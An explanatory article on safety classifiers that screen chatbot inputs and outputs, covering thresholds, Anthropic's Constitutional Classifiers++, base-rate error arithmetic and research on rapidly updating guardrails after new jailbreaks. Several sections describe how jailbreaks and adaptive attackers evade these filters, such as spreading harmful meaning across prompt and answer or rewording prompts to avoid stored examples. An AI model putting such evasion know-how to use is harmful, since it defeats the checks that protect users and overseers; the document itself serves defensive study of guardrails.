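# Adaptive classification of AI inputs and outputs: how safety classifiers are updated from what they learn

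## What a safety classifier does and which of its parts can change

A safety classifier is a model, separate from the main AI model, that labels users' messages or the main model's answers as allowed or harmful. Engineers also call it a guardrail or a guard model. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers because, even when the main model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, some users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A classifier gives the company a second way to stop these exchanges, and the company can change it without retraining the main model.

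A company eventually has to change its safety classifier. People devise attacks that the training data did not cover, and users complain about harmless requests that the classifier blocked. Sometimes the company decides that its list of harms left out a whole category. Adaptive classification is the practice of changing a safety classifier after release in response to such evidence. How well this can work depends a good deal on which part of the classifier changes and how many of its flags were correct before the change.

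### From a text to an action

What a classifier computes is a number. Most current classifiers are language models, or small networks attached to one, and the last step of their calculation yields a value *z* (the logit) that a standard function squeezes into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the classifier flags the text when its score *s* reaches *t*. A classifier that covers several kinds of harm computes a separate score for each category of harm, such as malware development, and each category can have its own threshold.

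OpenAI's free moderation service keeps these layers separate. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, a flag for each category and a score for each category. The developer decides what to do with them. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide recommends using the overall flag for a first decision and the category scores for logging, routing, audit trails or human review queues. A developer can also request an answer and its moderation scores together, but OpenAI warns that the main model still writes its answer as usual, so the developer has to check the scores before showing the answer to anyone. One company can therefore train the classifier while another decides how strict it is. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a page on connecting OpenAI's service to NVIDIA's guardrail software, gives an example in which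 the deployer refuses everything OpenAI flags and then applies its own cut-off of 0.5 to the violence score.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases the action on the category itself. Its page for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists four named categories (cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning) and a general one for other breaches of its usage policy. A block can come before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. In many cases, a less capable model then takes over the request. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current routes for the Fable models, the most capable ones Anthropic offers to the general public. Biology requests and requests about developing frontier models go to Claude Opus 5, requests for offensive hacking techniques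 go to Opus 4.8, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning are not passed to another model.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder measure than stopping the response. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company adds instructions to the main model's prompt so that the model answers differently. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or the loss of the account.

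### Where classifiers sit

An input classifier screens the user's request before the main model starts work. This saves computing power, but the classifier must judge the request without seeing the answer, and the harm may show only there. An output classifier screens the answer, where any harmful content would appear. This adds delay unless the classifier can score the answer while the model is still writing it.

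Many services filter both the prompt and the model's answer. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. An attack succeeds only if the prompt gets past the input filter, the model gives a harmful answer, and that answer gets past the output filter. When they ran known jailbreaks through the whole chain, nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of the filters they tried. They concluded that earlier studies, which tested the main model alone, may have overstated how often attacks work in practice. This is encouraging, but a given service runs only one or two filters, which may not be the ones that detect a particular attack. Most of the attacks tested were also designed to beat the main model, not the filters.

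A classifier can also work inside the main model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts these guardrails by whether they act before, during or after generation. Those that act during generation use the model's internal states, which only the company that runs the model can access unless the weights are public.

An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request that led to it, which matters when neither looks harmful alone. The exchange may also contain more than the user typed. Anthropic, for example, checks everything that reaches the model, including stored memory, files and web search results, so an attached document can trigger a block.

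Offline classification runs after the user has received the answer, so it cannot block that answer. It can, however, use more time and compare many conversations, which is the only way to detect some misuse. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, looking for operations whose individual messages seem innocent. Offline review can also help improve the live classifier, because it is one of the few ways to find harmful exchanges that the live classifier missed.

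### A production design: Constitutional Classifiers++

Few companies publish details of how their live classifiers work. The fullest recent account is of a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor, from 2025, consisted of an input classifier and an output classifier, both trained on synthetic data that Anthropic generated from a constitution, a set of written rules about what is allowed. By Anthropic's figures, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Because one classifier judged the request and the other judged the answer, an attacker could also evade them by spreading or disguising the harmful meaning so that it was clear only when the two were read together.

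*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the growing answer batch by batch in the context of that prompt. Paid human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts to break the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design, but it cost 50% more to run.

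The remedy was to check most of the traffic with a method that needs much less computation. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all its layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small external classifier takes some 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

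The probe has to classify an exchange at every token, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous, and a naive training method would push the probe to rate that shared opening as more dangerous. The researchers therefore weighted the training so that the probe was not penalized for classifying the opening as harmless. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word could not trigger a flag.

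When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system does not refuse. It sends the exchange to the second stage, a larger classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Only this combined value determines whether the user gets a refusal. Keeping the probe in the sum helps because its mistakes and the larger classifier's overlap less than those of two external classifiers.

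The team ran the system in shadow mode for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the combined score would have led to refusals on 0.05% of it, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts | Real traffic refused |
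|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus external classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is well supported. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4. The reduction in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, measured from the 2025 system's refusal rate of 0.38%. Measured from the team's rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The bottom figure in the weaknesses column is based on one discovery in 198,000 attempts, so a second would have doubled it. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that works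 across most questions in a field, against the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some against the version with two external classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Error rates when harm is rare

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how much of the traffic is harmful in the first place. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks or flags. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular flag is right, which is the classifier's precision:

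precision = true flags / (true flags + false flags)

In a hypothetical set of 10 million conversations, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, so 1,000 are harmful and 9,999,000 are harmless. The classifier in this example catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
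| Precision | about 16% | about 2% |

At the lower false positive rate, a reviewer goes through about six flags to find one harmful conversation, and at the higher rate more than fifty. At the lower rate, even catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of correct flags only from 16% to just under 17%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless conversation in 10,500.

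The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic's probe escalates instead of refusing. If it blocked 5.5% of these 10 million conversations, it would stop 550,000 to catch at most 1,000 harmful ones, a precision below 0.2%.

The false positive rate is easier to measure than the true positive rate. With harm this rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic that a classifier flags approximates its false positive rate. (Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, while Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries; the two are almost the same.) The true positive rate can't be measured from traffic in this way, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went unflagged. Companies instead estimate it on collections of known attacks, which can't include attacks nobody has thought of yet. Cunningham and colleagues, for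 example, compared their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers.

### The five parts that can change

An operator who wants different behaviour from a classifier has five places to intervene.

The threshold is the quickest part to change. Lowering it makes the classifier catch more harm and block more harmless requests; raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold does not improve the classifier's ranking of requests. If a harmless chemistry question scores higher than a disguised dangerous one, no threshold will separate them correctly. Operators also choose thresholds for different purposes within one system. In the version with two external classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the larger one to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the smaller one to pass on the vast majority of known attacks for further checking,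 regardless of how many false positives this caused. Anthropic also leaves a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so as to miss less harm. It made this margin wider for the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5 than for those of earlier models.

Retraining the classifier's weights changes how it ranks texts. It requires labelled data and computing time. It also requires a new round of tests, because retraining can shift the score of any text, including texts unrelated to the problem that prompted it.

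Some classifiers compare each new text with a bank of labelled examples and classify it according to the nearest matches. Wang and colleagues cite RigorLLM, a guardrail that uses this nearest-neighbour method. Adding an example to the bank takes effect at once, without retraining, and mostly affects texts that resemble the new example. This narrow effect is useful for stopping one known attack, but it is a limitation if the attackers have already switched to a different one.

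Anthropic describes its classifiers as either fine-tuned or prompted, and the written policy affects each kind differently. A prompted classifier receives the rules as part of its input each time, so adding a sentence to them can change its next verdict. If a classifier was instead trained on data generated from a constitution, the added sentence has no effect until someone generates new data and retrains the classifier.

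The last part that can change is the list of categories. A new category needs a score, a threshold, an action and usually training data. Companies also change what existing categories cover. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four bands, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, and reserves the right to add items to the prohibited band or remove them. The action that follows a flag is separate from the classifier, so Anthropic could send flagged biology requests to a different model without changing any scores.

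Several parts of a classifier usually change at once. When OpenAI moved its moderation service to a model based on GPT-4o, it changed the weights, added harm categories and calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that a text belongs to the category. A violence score of 0.5 may therefore not mean the same thing under the new model as it did under the old one, so deployers who set their own cut-off and leave it unchanged can unintentionally make their filter stricter or more lenient.

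### Static, periodically updated and closed-loop classifiers

A static classifier behaves the same way after release until people replace it. With a periodically updated classifier, people collect evidence, decide what to change, test the result and release it. A closed-loop classifier changes in response to the traffic it handles, without a person approving each change. Both periodically updated and closed-loop classifiers are called "adaptive" if the changes are based on data gathered in use.

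Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 is updated periodically. The company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Then, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt benign uses, consulting experts, generating new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. In the company's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. At every step, people decided how the evidence would change the classifier. A closed loop lacks that check. At the 16% precision in the base-rate example, a loop that treated its own flags as correct labels would learn from about five mistakes for every true case.

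Wang and colleagues' survey divides guardrails into static ones, which analyse an input as it stands, and dynamic ones, which alter the input, for instance by rewording it, to break whatever makes an attack work. The survey's introduction glosses these terms as "predefined" and "adaptive", which can mislead, because a dynamic guardrail need not learn anything. SmoothLLM, one of the survey's dynamic examples, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, collects the model's answers to them and takes a vote, but it learns nothing from one prompt to the next. A classifier that its owner retrains every week on fresh attacks would count as static if it scores inputs unaltered. The distinction is still useful because it separates what a guardrail does to a single input from whether the guardrail changes over time. A randomised guardrail can give two verdicts on the same prompt within a minute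 without being updated, so differing verdicts do not by themselves show that a guardrail has changed.

Cunningham and colleagues use "adaptive computation" in yet another sense, for a cascade that runs more computation on suspicious exchanges. The cascade's weights and thresholds stay fixed.

In most borderline cases, a change to a classifier counts as "adaptive" if it would not have happened in the same way without anyone using the service.

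A blocklist, a plain list of forbidden strings, is adaptive if a script adds entries every night from the attacks seen that day, because the list would not have gained those entries without the attacks. This is true even though it has no trained weights and each entry catches only its own string. If the nightly entries come from an outside supplier, the list is up to date but not adaptive, because it would have grown anyway. An adaptive safeguard therefore doesn't necessarily generalise from one attack to the next, and a company that advertises one may have nothing more than the nightly script.

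A classifier with fixed weights that receives a new policy text is harder to label as static or adaptive. Its weights haven't changed, but it may block requests on Tuesday that it allowed on Monday. Whether it has adapted depends on why the text changed. If the operator rewrote a rule because users kept complaining about wrongly blocked requests, the classifier has adapted, with a person in the loop. If a new law forced the change, one static classifier has been replaced by another with different instructions.

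A threshold that recalibrates itself easily passes the test. Suppose the operator wants a steady workload for its reviewers and lets the threshold move so that the classifier always flags the same share of traffic. This is fully a closed loop, although the ranking of texts never changes. In the example above, the classifier produced about 5,950 flags. Suppose an attack then raises the number of harmful conversations from 1,000 to 10,000 out of 10 million. With a fixed threshold, the classifier would still catch 95% of them, raising about 14,500 flags and missing 500. The self-adjusting threshold would rise until only 5,950 flags remained, so at least 4,050 harmful conversations would get through even if every flag were correct. An operator can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on a fixed collection of ordinary conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat, because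 an attack on the service doesn't change the collection.

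## Learning to block a new attack from a few examples

A safety classifier may need to change quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that a company watch for attacks that succeed and, after seeing a few examples, adapt its defences to block other attacks of the same kind. They called this rapid response. Most earlier research had tried to make such changes unnecessary by building defences that would resist every attack from the start. Peng and colleagues proposed giving up that goal because attackers had publicly broken strong new defences within hours of their release, and ten years of similar work on image classifiers had made little progress.

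Their starting point, that no defence is perfectly robust, still holds two years later. Cunningham and colleagues concede it at the start of their 2026 account of Anthropic's newer classifiers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test of current models, known attacks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Results varied widely between systems, and three gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests.

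### From one example to a thousand

A company that has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one example of it, which is too little to train on. Peng and colleagues therefore used proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of an observed attack. They gave the model, Llama 3.1 70B, one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new request. They repeated this until they had 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. They then added ordinary user queries from WildChat as examples of what the classifier should allow.

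The training examples keep the same strategy but change the request each time. If they all asked for the same thing, the classifier could learn to block that topic and still miss the strategy.

Proliferation sometimes fails. Some of the variants looked like attacks but no longer contained the harmful request, and one was a request for an emergency warning device instead of a weapon. Unless someone removes them, these harmless requests enter the training data labeled as harmful. Some models also refuse to write variants. *Rapid Poison* (2026), a study of how attackers can poison rapid response, used Gemini because GPT and Claude models refused.

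### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five methods, all of which used the same kind of proliferated data.

| Method | How the team built it | What happens to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes a search pattern for each attack and gets up to five tries | The system blocks the prompt if any pattern matches |
| Fine-tuned guard | The team retrains the input classifier on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless queries | The retrained classifier scores the prompt |
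| Classifier on embeddings | A small model turns each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless queries | The simple classifier scores the prompt's embedding |
| Retrieved examples | The team stores the attacks and leaves the classifier's weights alone | The classifier receives the five most similar stored attacks as examples |
| Defensive suffix | A language model writes a short reminder that stops each attack without making the main model refuse a harmless prompt | The system adds the reminder that belongs to the most similar known attack |

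The first four methods decide whether to block a prompt, while the defensive suffix changes the main model's input and leaves that decision to the model.

To test the methods, the team built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench from six families of attack. They ran each family on one set of 100 harmful requests to get training examples and on a second set to get test attacks of the same form. On a third set, they ran an altered version of each family, which the defences had not seen. Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta, screened the inputs to the three protected models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The team assumed that a company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, but not in time to stop it.

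With one example from each attack family, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of seen attacks by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over the three systems. Text patterns also worked well on seen attacks, reducing their success rate more than fifteenfold with one example per family. But text patterns and the classifier on embeddings lost much more of their effect on the variants than the guard did. Retrieved examples lost less, and the defensive suffix sometimes worked better on the variants than on the attacks it was built for.

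All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat queries, but the fine-tuned guard increased them only slightly. The team reset the guard's threshold after retraining to keep its refusal rate unchanged, so the guard must have become better at ranking attacks above harmless prompts.

Part of this improvement may be specific to the test. Peng and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat, so fine-tuning also taught it what WildChat queries look like. WildChat's creators had also filtered out inappropriate content, so the dataset contains few of the harmless but sensitive requests that a classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

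### Why fine-tuning carried over to variants

A text pattern matches characters, and the model that wrote the patterns had to match the attack without matching any prompt in a fixed set of harmless ones. An easy way to do that is to choose a phrase that occurs only in the attack, but the pattern then misses the same strategy in different words. Fine-tuning instead adjusts a language model that already represents much of what a prompt means. When that model trains on a thousand variants that have different requests but the same strategy, the strategy is the most useful thing for it to learn.

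The experiment did not isolate this cause, but the other methods' results fit it. The embedding classifier also learned from the variants, but it could only fit a boundary to the fixed embeddings of a small, general-purpose model, and it did poorly on unseen forms of attack. Fine-tuning and retrieved examples both used the guard's own language ability, and their performance dropped less on those forms.

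Fine-tuning also gained the most from proliferation. Averaged over seen and unseen forms, attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard 12% of the time without proliferation and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 attempts per family. For the version without proliferation, the team repeated the original examples to match the size of the larger training set, so the improvement came from the variety of the data. Proliferation only about halved the success rate of attacks against text patterns and the classifier on embeddings.

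Using a more capable model to write the variants made less difference. The models tried ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily. The other methods hardly benefited from a stronger model.

The test covered only variants from attack families of which the defences had already seen an example, and nobody redesigned an attack to beat the updated guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know which method a company uses to respond may be able to exploit it.

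### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic tried the same approach on attacks by people, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It took about 16,000 prompts from testers who had been trying to break an early version of its classifiers, and split them in half by date. It then generated variants of the earlier prompts, trained a new classifier on them and tested it on the later prompts. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

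A split by date is a harder test than a random split, which would put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. It is still easier than real use, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier and had not tried to get around the new one.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. The false positive rate on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both rates are far higher than they would be on everyday traffic, because these questions resemble the material the classifier is meant to block. The update therefore most affected users who do legitimate biology, and filtered WildChat queries would barely represent them. Anthropic thinks that the classifier began blocking more general biology and that training it on additional advanced but harmless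 questions would probably correct this.

### Storing attacks instead of retraining

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) prefer to avoid retraining altogether. They object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive, that a model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, and that a company with several models may have to retrain each of them. The last objection hardly applies to Peng and colleagues' best method, because one separate classifier can protect several models. The other two apply to any classifier that a company updates often.

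Chen and colleagues propose Safety Context Retrieval, which adds examples of refusals to the main model's prompt. The system stores 50,000 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When a new attack appears, the operator adds a batch of prompts that use it, also paired with refusals. For each incoming query, the system finds the most similar stored requests and places them, with their refusals, before the query. These examples show the main model how to respond to this kind of attack.

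The team tested this on three attacks that they treated as new, adding 100 examples of each. Averaged over three small open models, the attacks' success rates fell from 13.3% to 0%, from 53.4% to 20.4% and from 58.3% to 9.7%. Looking up relevant examples worked better than using a fixed set of refusal examples, which gave rates of 1.7%, 40.8% and 20.3%. For two of the attacks, the system needed only 8 to 16 stored examples to find the right kind almost every time.

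Chen and colleagues found that the lookup and the longer prompts increased running time on a standard test by two-thirds and that the lookup model nearly doubled memory use, but they call the extra computing manageable. They checked the effect on ordinary use with tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, which contain few harmless requests that look like attacks.

#### LADE and attackers who adapt again

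Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, use stored examples to decide whether to block a query. Before a language model writes the first token of its answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Lee and colleagues selected the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless queries. Their classifier, LADE, treats these 500 probabilities as the coordinates of a point, x(q), and measures the average distance from that point to the *K* nearest stored harmful queries:

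d(q) = (1/K) · Σ ‖x(q) − x_j‖

The team set *K* to 5. LADE blocks a query when d(q) is at or below a threshold, because a short distance means the query resembles known harmful ones. In the team's tests, the check took 34 milliseconds per query, compared with 86 for Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer classifier, and 553 for WildGuard, another open classifier. The check is fast because it uses probabilities that the main model has to compute anyway.

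Lee and colleagues also tested several rounds of attack and defence. LADE at first detected only 42% of the prompts from one automated attack. After the researchers stored prompts it had missed, without retraining anything, it detected 93.5% of new prompts from the same attack. But it also blocked more harmless queries, up from 2.2% to 5.4%. At that rate, it would block about 540,000 of the 10 million conversations in the earlier base-rate example.

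Some increase in false positives is hard to avoid with this design. LADE blocks anything close enough to a stored attack, so adding examples can only enlarge the blocked region unless the operator also tightens the threshold. A second store, for harmless queries, might help. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a detector that uses one to reduce false positives.

The researchers then ran an automated search for prompts that would avoid detection, assuming the attacker knew everything about LADE, including the stored examples and the threshold. With the earlier attacks stored as extra examples, LADE's detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. Without them, it fell to 24%.

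Classifiers with trained weights did no better against this kind of attacker. In a separate test with 50 harmful prompts, in which the search targeted each classifier in turn, WildGuard detected 22%, Llama Guard 4 none, and LADE without the extra examples 48%. Lee and colleagues suggest that LADE has an advantage because it reads the main model's own probabilities, so the attacker has to change these and still get a harmful answer from the same model. Fooling a separate classifier depends less on what the main model does.

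LADE's dependence on the main model is also a weakness. It works less well if that model has had little safety training, and its false positives vary from model to model. It blocked 82 of 500 ordinary instructions when it ran with Mistral 7B, but only one of those 82 when it ran with Llama 3 8B. A company that changes its main model would have to measure the error rates again.

#### GuardrailAgent and automatic feedback

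*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a closed loop. The system has separate stores of about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers, and about 900 answers that models gave to successful attacks. An input agent, a language model with search tools, compares each prompt with the stored prompts. If it finds no close match, it checks the prompt against the strategies. An output agent then compares the main model's answer with the stored answers.

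The system adds to its stores by regularly searching for new datasets and papers. When the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the prompt also becomes a candidate for the prompt store and can be added without human approval. In a test that began without stored knowledge and used only this feedback, the input agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

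Once its stores were filled, the system detected 93.9% of attacks on one of the three main models tested, compared with 72% for Llama Guard 4. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harm a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 95.8. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One request for a day's itinerary in Rome matched a travel-planning prompt that had ended up in a public collection of jailbreaks. Collecting examples automatically brings in such labelling mistakes along with real attacks.

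Detection was weaker for two kinds of attack whose wording changes a lot between attempts, at 70% to 91% depending on the main model. Among attacks that had drawn a harmful answer, the input agent missed 13.7%, and the output agent caught only 15.9% of the missed attacks. The system had the most to learn from these missed attacks, but about five in six never reached the prompt store through the feedback loop.

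Chang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. They had a language model reword 1,440 attack prompts until they no longer resembled the stored ones. Of the reworded prompts, 16.1% got past the prompt store, but only 1.4% passed the whole input check and drew a harmful answer. The equivalent figure for the original prompts was 4.9%, so the rewording seems to have weakened the attacks. GuardrailAgent's result looks much better than LADE's, but the rewording targeted only one part of GuardrailAgent, while Lee and colleagues' attacker could optimise against the whole of LADE.

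GuardrailAgent is also slow. The input agent takes 6.8 seconds per query, about 200 times as long as LADE, and the output agent adds 3.6 seconds. A chatbot company could more easily use such a system to review past conversations than to screen every message as it arrives.

### What rapid response assumes

Whether a company retrains its classifier or stores examples, it can respond to an attack only after seeing it, and the fix takes time. Peng and colleagues therefore say that rapid response can limit misuse only if the company notices failures and fixes them quickly, and if little harm happens in the meantime.

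#### Noticing the failure

In the benchmark, the researchers gave each defence a successful attack, whereas a company has to find attacks itself. Anthropic pays testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and runs stronger classifiers on past conversations. These measures should work well for attacks that many people know about. Peng and colleagues add that monitoring is most useful when most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

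A person who finds a jailbreak alone and tells nobody is much harder to notice. Anthropic considers this threat unlikely, because such a person would have to find the method well before the paid testers and everyone who posts jailbreaks online. That argument depends on many capable people looking for the same kinds of jailbreaks.

Automatic monitoring can also miss failures. In the experiments in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a guardrail meant to learn from unfamiliar inputs failed to learn new categories of harm because its detector did not flag texts in those categories as unfamiliar.

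#### Fixing it quickly

The evidence here is stronger, at least for attacks that resemble earlier ones. Anthropic can train and evaluate a classifier in an afternoon, but deploying it can add days. The company says it can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days overall, so most of the delay comes from other steps, such as deciding what to change and releasing it safely. More recently, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls.

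Some attacks exploit weaknesses that new examples cannot fix. One example is the gap between separate input and output classifiers, which led Anthropic to build its exchange classifier. The company expects such design changes to take weeks to months.

#### Avoiding harm in between

Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. Rapid response suits cases where a malicious user needs help for a long time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a developer that takes a month to respond. A month is too long if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, but it may be enough if a novice would need months to cause that harm.

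Anthropic's own argument relies on the longer timescale. It assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It then estimates that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on one day out of every five to ten, or less. This is a judgement about the future, and it can be broken down roughly as follows, provided that the jailbreaks do not overlap:

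share of days exposed = (jailbreaks per year × days until each is fixed) / 365

Anthropic's range of one day in ten to one day in five is about 36 to 73 days a year. If every fix took five days, that would correspond to about 7 to 15 serious public jailbreaks a year. Someone working on a weapon for two months would have access on 6 to 12 days.

How much protection this gives depends on when the person needs the answers. Frequent interruptions are a serious obstacle if each question arises from the previous week's laboratory work, but a single day may be enough if the person can ask for a complete plan in one sitting. Anthropic says it cannot confidently judge how likely this second case is, although it thinks sustained help would be much more useful.

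The estimate also holds only if serious jailbreaks are rare. Anthropic's evidence in 2025 included a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. Anthropic then deployed smaller classifiers than those in the challenge and warned that the deployed system might be less robust.

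Results from 2026 make it harder to assume that universal jailbreaks are rare. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. These cases do not directly contradict Anthropic's estimate, because the institute's staff are experts and the jailbreaks they find do not automatically become public. But if outsiders found and published such jailbreaks five times as often, Anthropic would have to fix them five times as fast to keep the share of days exposed from rising.

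A company that cannot keep up with new attacks can still restrict access to the model while the risk remains high, as in the example safety case. This works even when nobody yet knows how to block the attack, but it also takes the model away from people who were using it harmlessly.

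## Finding what the classifier misses and retraining it automatically

Rapid response depends on someone noticing the attack, but many harmful conversations look ordinary in the logs. Several recent systems automate part of the search for these conversations, the retraining of the classifier, or both.

### New disguises and new harms

A classifier can miss a familiar harm when it appears in an unfamiliar form. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and on the same prompts in three known disguises. It caught 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the prompts in the three disguises.

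A classifier can also miss a text with ordinary wording because it hasn't learned that the subject is harmful. For example, a bank may want its customer-service chatbot to refuse betting advice. If the classifier's training data contained nothing about gambling, it treats a question about how much to stake like any other question about money.

These two kinds of miss need different searches. A disguised request usually looks strange, so software can detect it without understanding it. But a new harm described in plain words looks normal, so a search for strange text may miss it.

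### AdaptiveGuard: learning from strange inputs

AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier designed to detect unusual texts. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator that was building a customer chatbot. They based it on GPT-2, an early language model with 137 million parameters, and trained it on about 19,000 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe. During training they also used about 17,000 jailbreak prompts to widen the gap between the model's confidence on ordinary texts and on unusual ones.

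For each new prompt *x*, AdaptiveGuard takes a list of numbers *f(x)* from its second-to-last layer. It then measures how far this list lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for class *c* (safe or unsafe), and Σ is a matrix that records how the features vary together in the training data. Σ makes a deviation count for more if training prompts rarely differ in that direction. The result is called the Mahalanobis distance. If a prompt's distances to both classes exceed a threshold, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. The best results came from a threshold that 99% of the training prompts stayed below.

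Only prompts above the threshold trigger an update. The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, partly so that the classifier loses less of what it learned in earlier training.

The team tested the detector on 1,050 prompts from ten known types of attack and 954 ordinary prompts. It told them apart with an F1 score of 96.1. They then updated the classifier with detected attacks, one at a time, and checked it on 50 others of the same type. The classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though one type took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85, compared with 80 for the better of two Llama Guard models.

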